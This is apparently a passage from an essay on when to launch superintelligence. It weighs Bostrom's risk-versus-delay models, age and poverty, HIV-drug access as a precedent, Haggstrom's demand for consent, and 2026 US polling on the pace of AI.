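The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain. Researchers can count the flaws they have fixed, but they don't know what share of the total danger those flaws represented. Yet at a 50% risk, this rate can determine whether to launch immediately or wait 9.4 years.

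The models also leave out some important outcomes. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his limits suggest. One reader worried instead that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If outcomes worse than death are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower, because a failed launch would then be worse for people than losing the 40 years they have left.

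In the model, the best remaining wait gets shorter as safety research lowers the risk. If it is three years today, it would be two years next year and one the year after. Another objection overlooks this progress. The critic argued that people alive next year could run the model again and get another three years, so no one would ever launch. Bostrom does worry that real people might keep postponing the launch, but that would not follow from the formula.

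Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't make the models useless, because they can also show which mistakes are worse. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, and the true risk is either 20% or 50%. In Bostrom's basic model:

| True risk | Life expectancy after an 8-month wait | Life expectancy after a 9.4-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,121 years | 1,033 years |
| 50% | 736 years | 910 years |

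People who prepare for a 50% risk of catastrophe when the true risk is 20% wait too long and lose about 8% of their life expectancy, while those who prepare for 20% when the true risk is 50% launch too soon and lose about 19%. Someone who thinks the two risks are equally likely should treat the risk as 35% and wait about six years. With real death rates, which are much lower than the model's, the loss from waiting too long would be even smaller.

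This argument for caution holds only if the delay reduces the risk. If safety research made no progress during those years, people would die waiting and the launch would be just as dangerous. Evidence about how quickly researchers are reducing the risk would therefore help more in deciding how long to wait than another estimate of how many lives AI might save, at least for people who already expect that number to be very large.

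## Who gains from speed, and who should decide

Bostrom's main timing models treat everyone alive as if they had 40 years left. An 80-year-old woman and her 30-year-old grandson have very different reasons to hurry, so the launch date that suits one may be bad for the other.

### A grandmother and her grandson

An American aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year and a 60% chance of dying within ten. For a 30-year-old the chances are about 0.15% and 2%. Suppose both of them mainly want to live to see a world in which superintelligence has ended ageing:

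chance of seeing it = chance of living until the launch × (1 − catastrophe probability)

The table assumes that the catastrophe probability is 20% today and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| | Launch today | Launch in one year | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability | 20% | 18% | 7% |
| Grandmother's chance | 80% | 78% | 37% |
| Grandson's chance | 80% | 82% | 91% |

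She should want the launch now, and he should want to wait. A 30-year-old whose doctors give him a year to live should also want the launch now.

Slow medical trials weaken her case for hurrying, because the people with the most reason to hurry are also the most likely to die during the trials. If the new treatments needed ten years of trials, she would have only about a 32% chance of living to receive them, even if the AI were launched today.

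Bostrom adds that people's current quality of life also matters. Someone who is poor or miserable loses less if the launch fails and gains more if it succeeds, so she could reasonably accept a higher risk than someone who is comfortable.

### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds and the poor have the most to gain.

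Bostrom argues that the poor don't have more reason to wait just because populations in poor countries are younger, since the age difference is too small. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

The argument changes if old people count as fortunate because they have already had long lives. Some ethicists hold that everyone is entitled to "fair innings", a normal lifespan of perhaps 70 years, and that people who haven't had one should come first. Bostrom discusses a related view he calls the "full cup", that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. On that view, an 80-year-old gains little from a launch, while a failed launch would take decades from a child, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

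Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. He sees no reason why people's years after 70 should be worth less than their earlier ones if AI restored them to youthful health. He also cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf had expected them to give up more.

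This is a good answer to the claim that old people have little to live for, but a weaker one to the claim about fairness. A child who dies in a failed launch loses the 70 years that the 80-year-old has already had, however much the older woman would enjoy living longer. The hospital study also supports Bostrom less than he suggests, because patients who won't trade a month of life for excellent health might also refuse a one-in-five chance of dying at once for a longer life.

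### Would the poor get the medicine?

Bostrom's case for priority assumes the new treatments would reach the poor. He notes that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but doesn't examine that question in his paper.

New treatments can take many years to reach patients in poor countries, as HIV drugs did. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs, and the American death rate from the disease fell by nearly half within a year. Treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, far more than African health services could pay. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, according to the World Health Organization, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, or 2% of those who needed them. That share didn't reach about half until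 2010, after foreign governments had spent billions of dollars on treatment programmes.

Most Africans who needed HIV drugs waited more than a decade after scientists had developed them, and millions died. A 97% price cut was not enough, because someone still had to pay for the pills, test people for the virus and staff the clinics. South Africa's government also resisted the drugs for years, and Harvard researchers later estimated that more than 330,000 people died as a result between 2000 and 2005.

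If scientists had developed the drug combinations a year later, African patients might have waited less than an extra year for treatment, because price cuts and foreign aid largely determined when it arrived. But the drugs had to be invented before anyone could provide them, and they have since saved millions of lives in Africa. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence also think it would make medicine extremely cheap and help to run the clinics. That might shorten the wait, though someone would still have to decide to provide the treatment.

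How much unequal access matters to Bostrom's argument depends on the size of the medical gain. Suppose a launch would add 20 years to the life of everyone who got the new medicine. In the now-or-never choice, someone with 40 years left who was sure to get the medicine should accept a risk of up to 33%. With only a one-in-three chance of getting it, the limit would fall to 14%. If the medicine offered 1,400 years, even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would justify a risk of up to 77%. The poor would face the full danger of a launch in either case, so unless the gain is enormous, unequal access gives them a reason to want more caution than the rich.

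Many of the worst off also need care that already exists. Children in poor countries still die of malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea, which doctors know how to prevent or treat. A government that wanted to put these children first could pay for that care now, at no risk to anyone else.

### Who has agreed to this?

Haggstrom doubts that people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and he objects to anyone making that choice for them. He considers the reply that people are confused about what they want and would favour an early launch if they thought it through, and he calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone for the sake of very long lives. In some of Bostrom's models, an immediate launch is still the best choice at that level of risk.

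He thinks developers need informed consent before they build superintelligence. He admits that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, because one refusal would be enough to stop them. He asks instead for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". He is shocked that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

The strongest reply is that people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports this, since on his account people who wait are already in mortal danger. If a launch needs the world's agreement because everyone's life depends on it, a ban would seem to need that agreement for the same reason.

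Haggstrom's side can answer that a launch creates a new danger for people who never asked for it, while a delay leaves them with dangers they already face. People can also reverse a delay, but not an extinction. A dying patient may volunteer for an untested drug because she alone bears the risk, but she can't accept the danger of superintelligence on everyone else's behalf, just as Pierson couldn't accept a delay for other patients.

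These are good reasons to demand more agreement for a launch than for a temporary delay. But a delay may still need some agreement, especially if governments impose it by force and keep extending it.

A majority vote might also treat the dying unfairly. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so most voters would be in much the same position as the grandson. Bostrom worries about a version of this problem in which the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy. They would have good reason to wait a few decades, and by then a similar group might have replaced them and decided to wait as well. A vote would be fairer to the sick if any delay had to end on a set date or once stated safety tests were met.

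### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI many times, and in two 2026 polls most said it was too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, which asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four per cent said too quickly and 8% too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly on a similar question, with 16% unsure.

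People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Opinion was similar before the summer's hacking incidents. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development.

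The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) measured support for a view closer to the argument for speed. About 36% of the US adults surveyed agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

Americans are much more hopeful about AI in medical research than about its other uses. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults what impact they expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). For jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one. The medical question went to 1,330 people in February and March.

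They are less sure about AI in their own care. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Forty-three per cent said AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% said it would do more harm than good. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want a human and AI together, and only 3% would want AI alone.

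Polls suggest that the old and the poor are less keen on speed than others, although they should be the keenest if people answered out of self-interest as Bostrom describes it. In a May 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% of all adults but 79% of those aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern among registered voters. Yet in the Annenberg survey, 63% of those aged 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that poorer Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit.

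Many old and poor people say they want slower AI development, which makes it harder to argue for speed on their behalf. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who points out that what people say they want can differ from what would serve their own interests. An old woman may care more about her grandchildren than about her own chance of a cure, or may doubt that superintelligence would cure her. Poorer people may expect to lose their jobs long before they see any new medicine.

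None of these questions covered how long people would wait for a cure, or what risk of extinction they would accept to get it sooner. Americans are also only about 4% of humanity, so even if they all agreed, that would not be the consent Haggstrom wants.

Americans also have little confidence in the people now making these decisions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapprove of how President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, is handling AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans who should make decisions about advanced AI, international scientific bodies came first and AI companies fourth.
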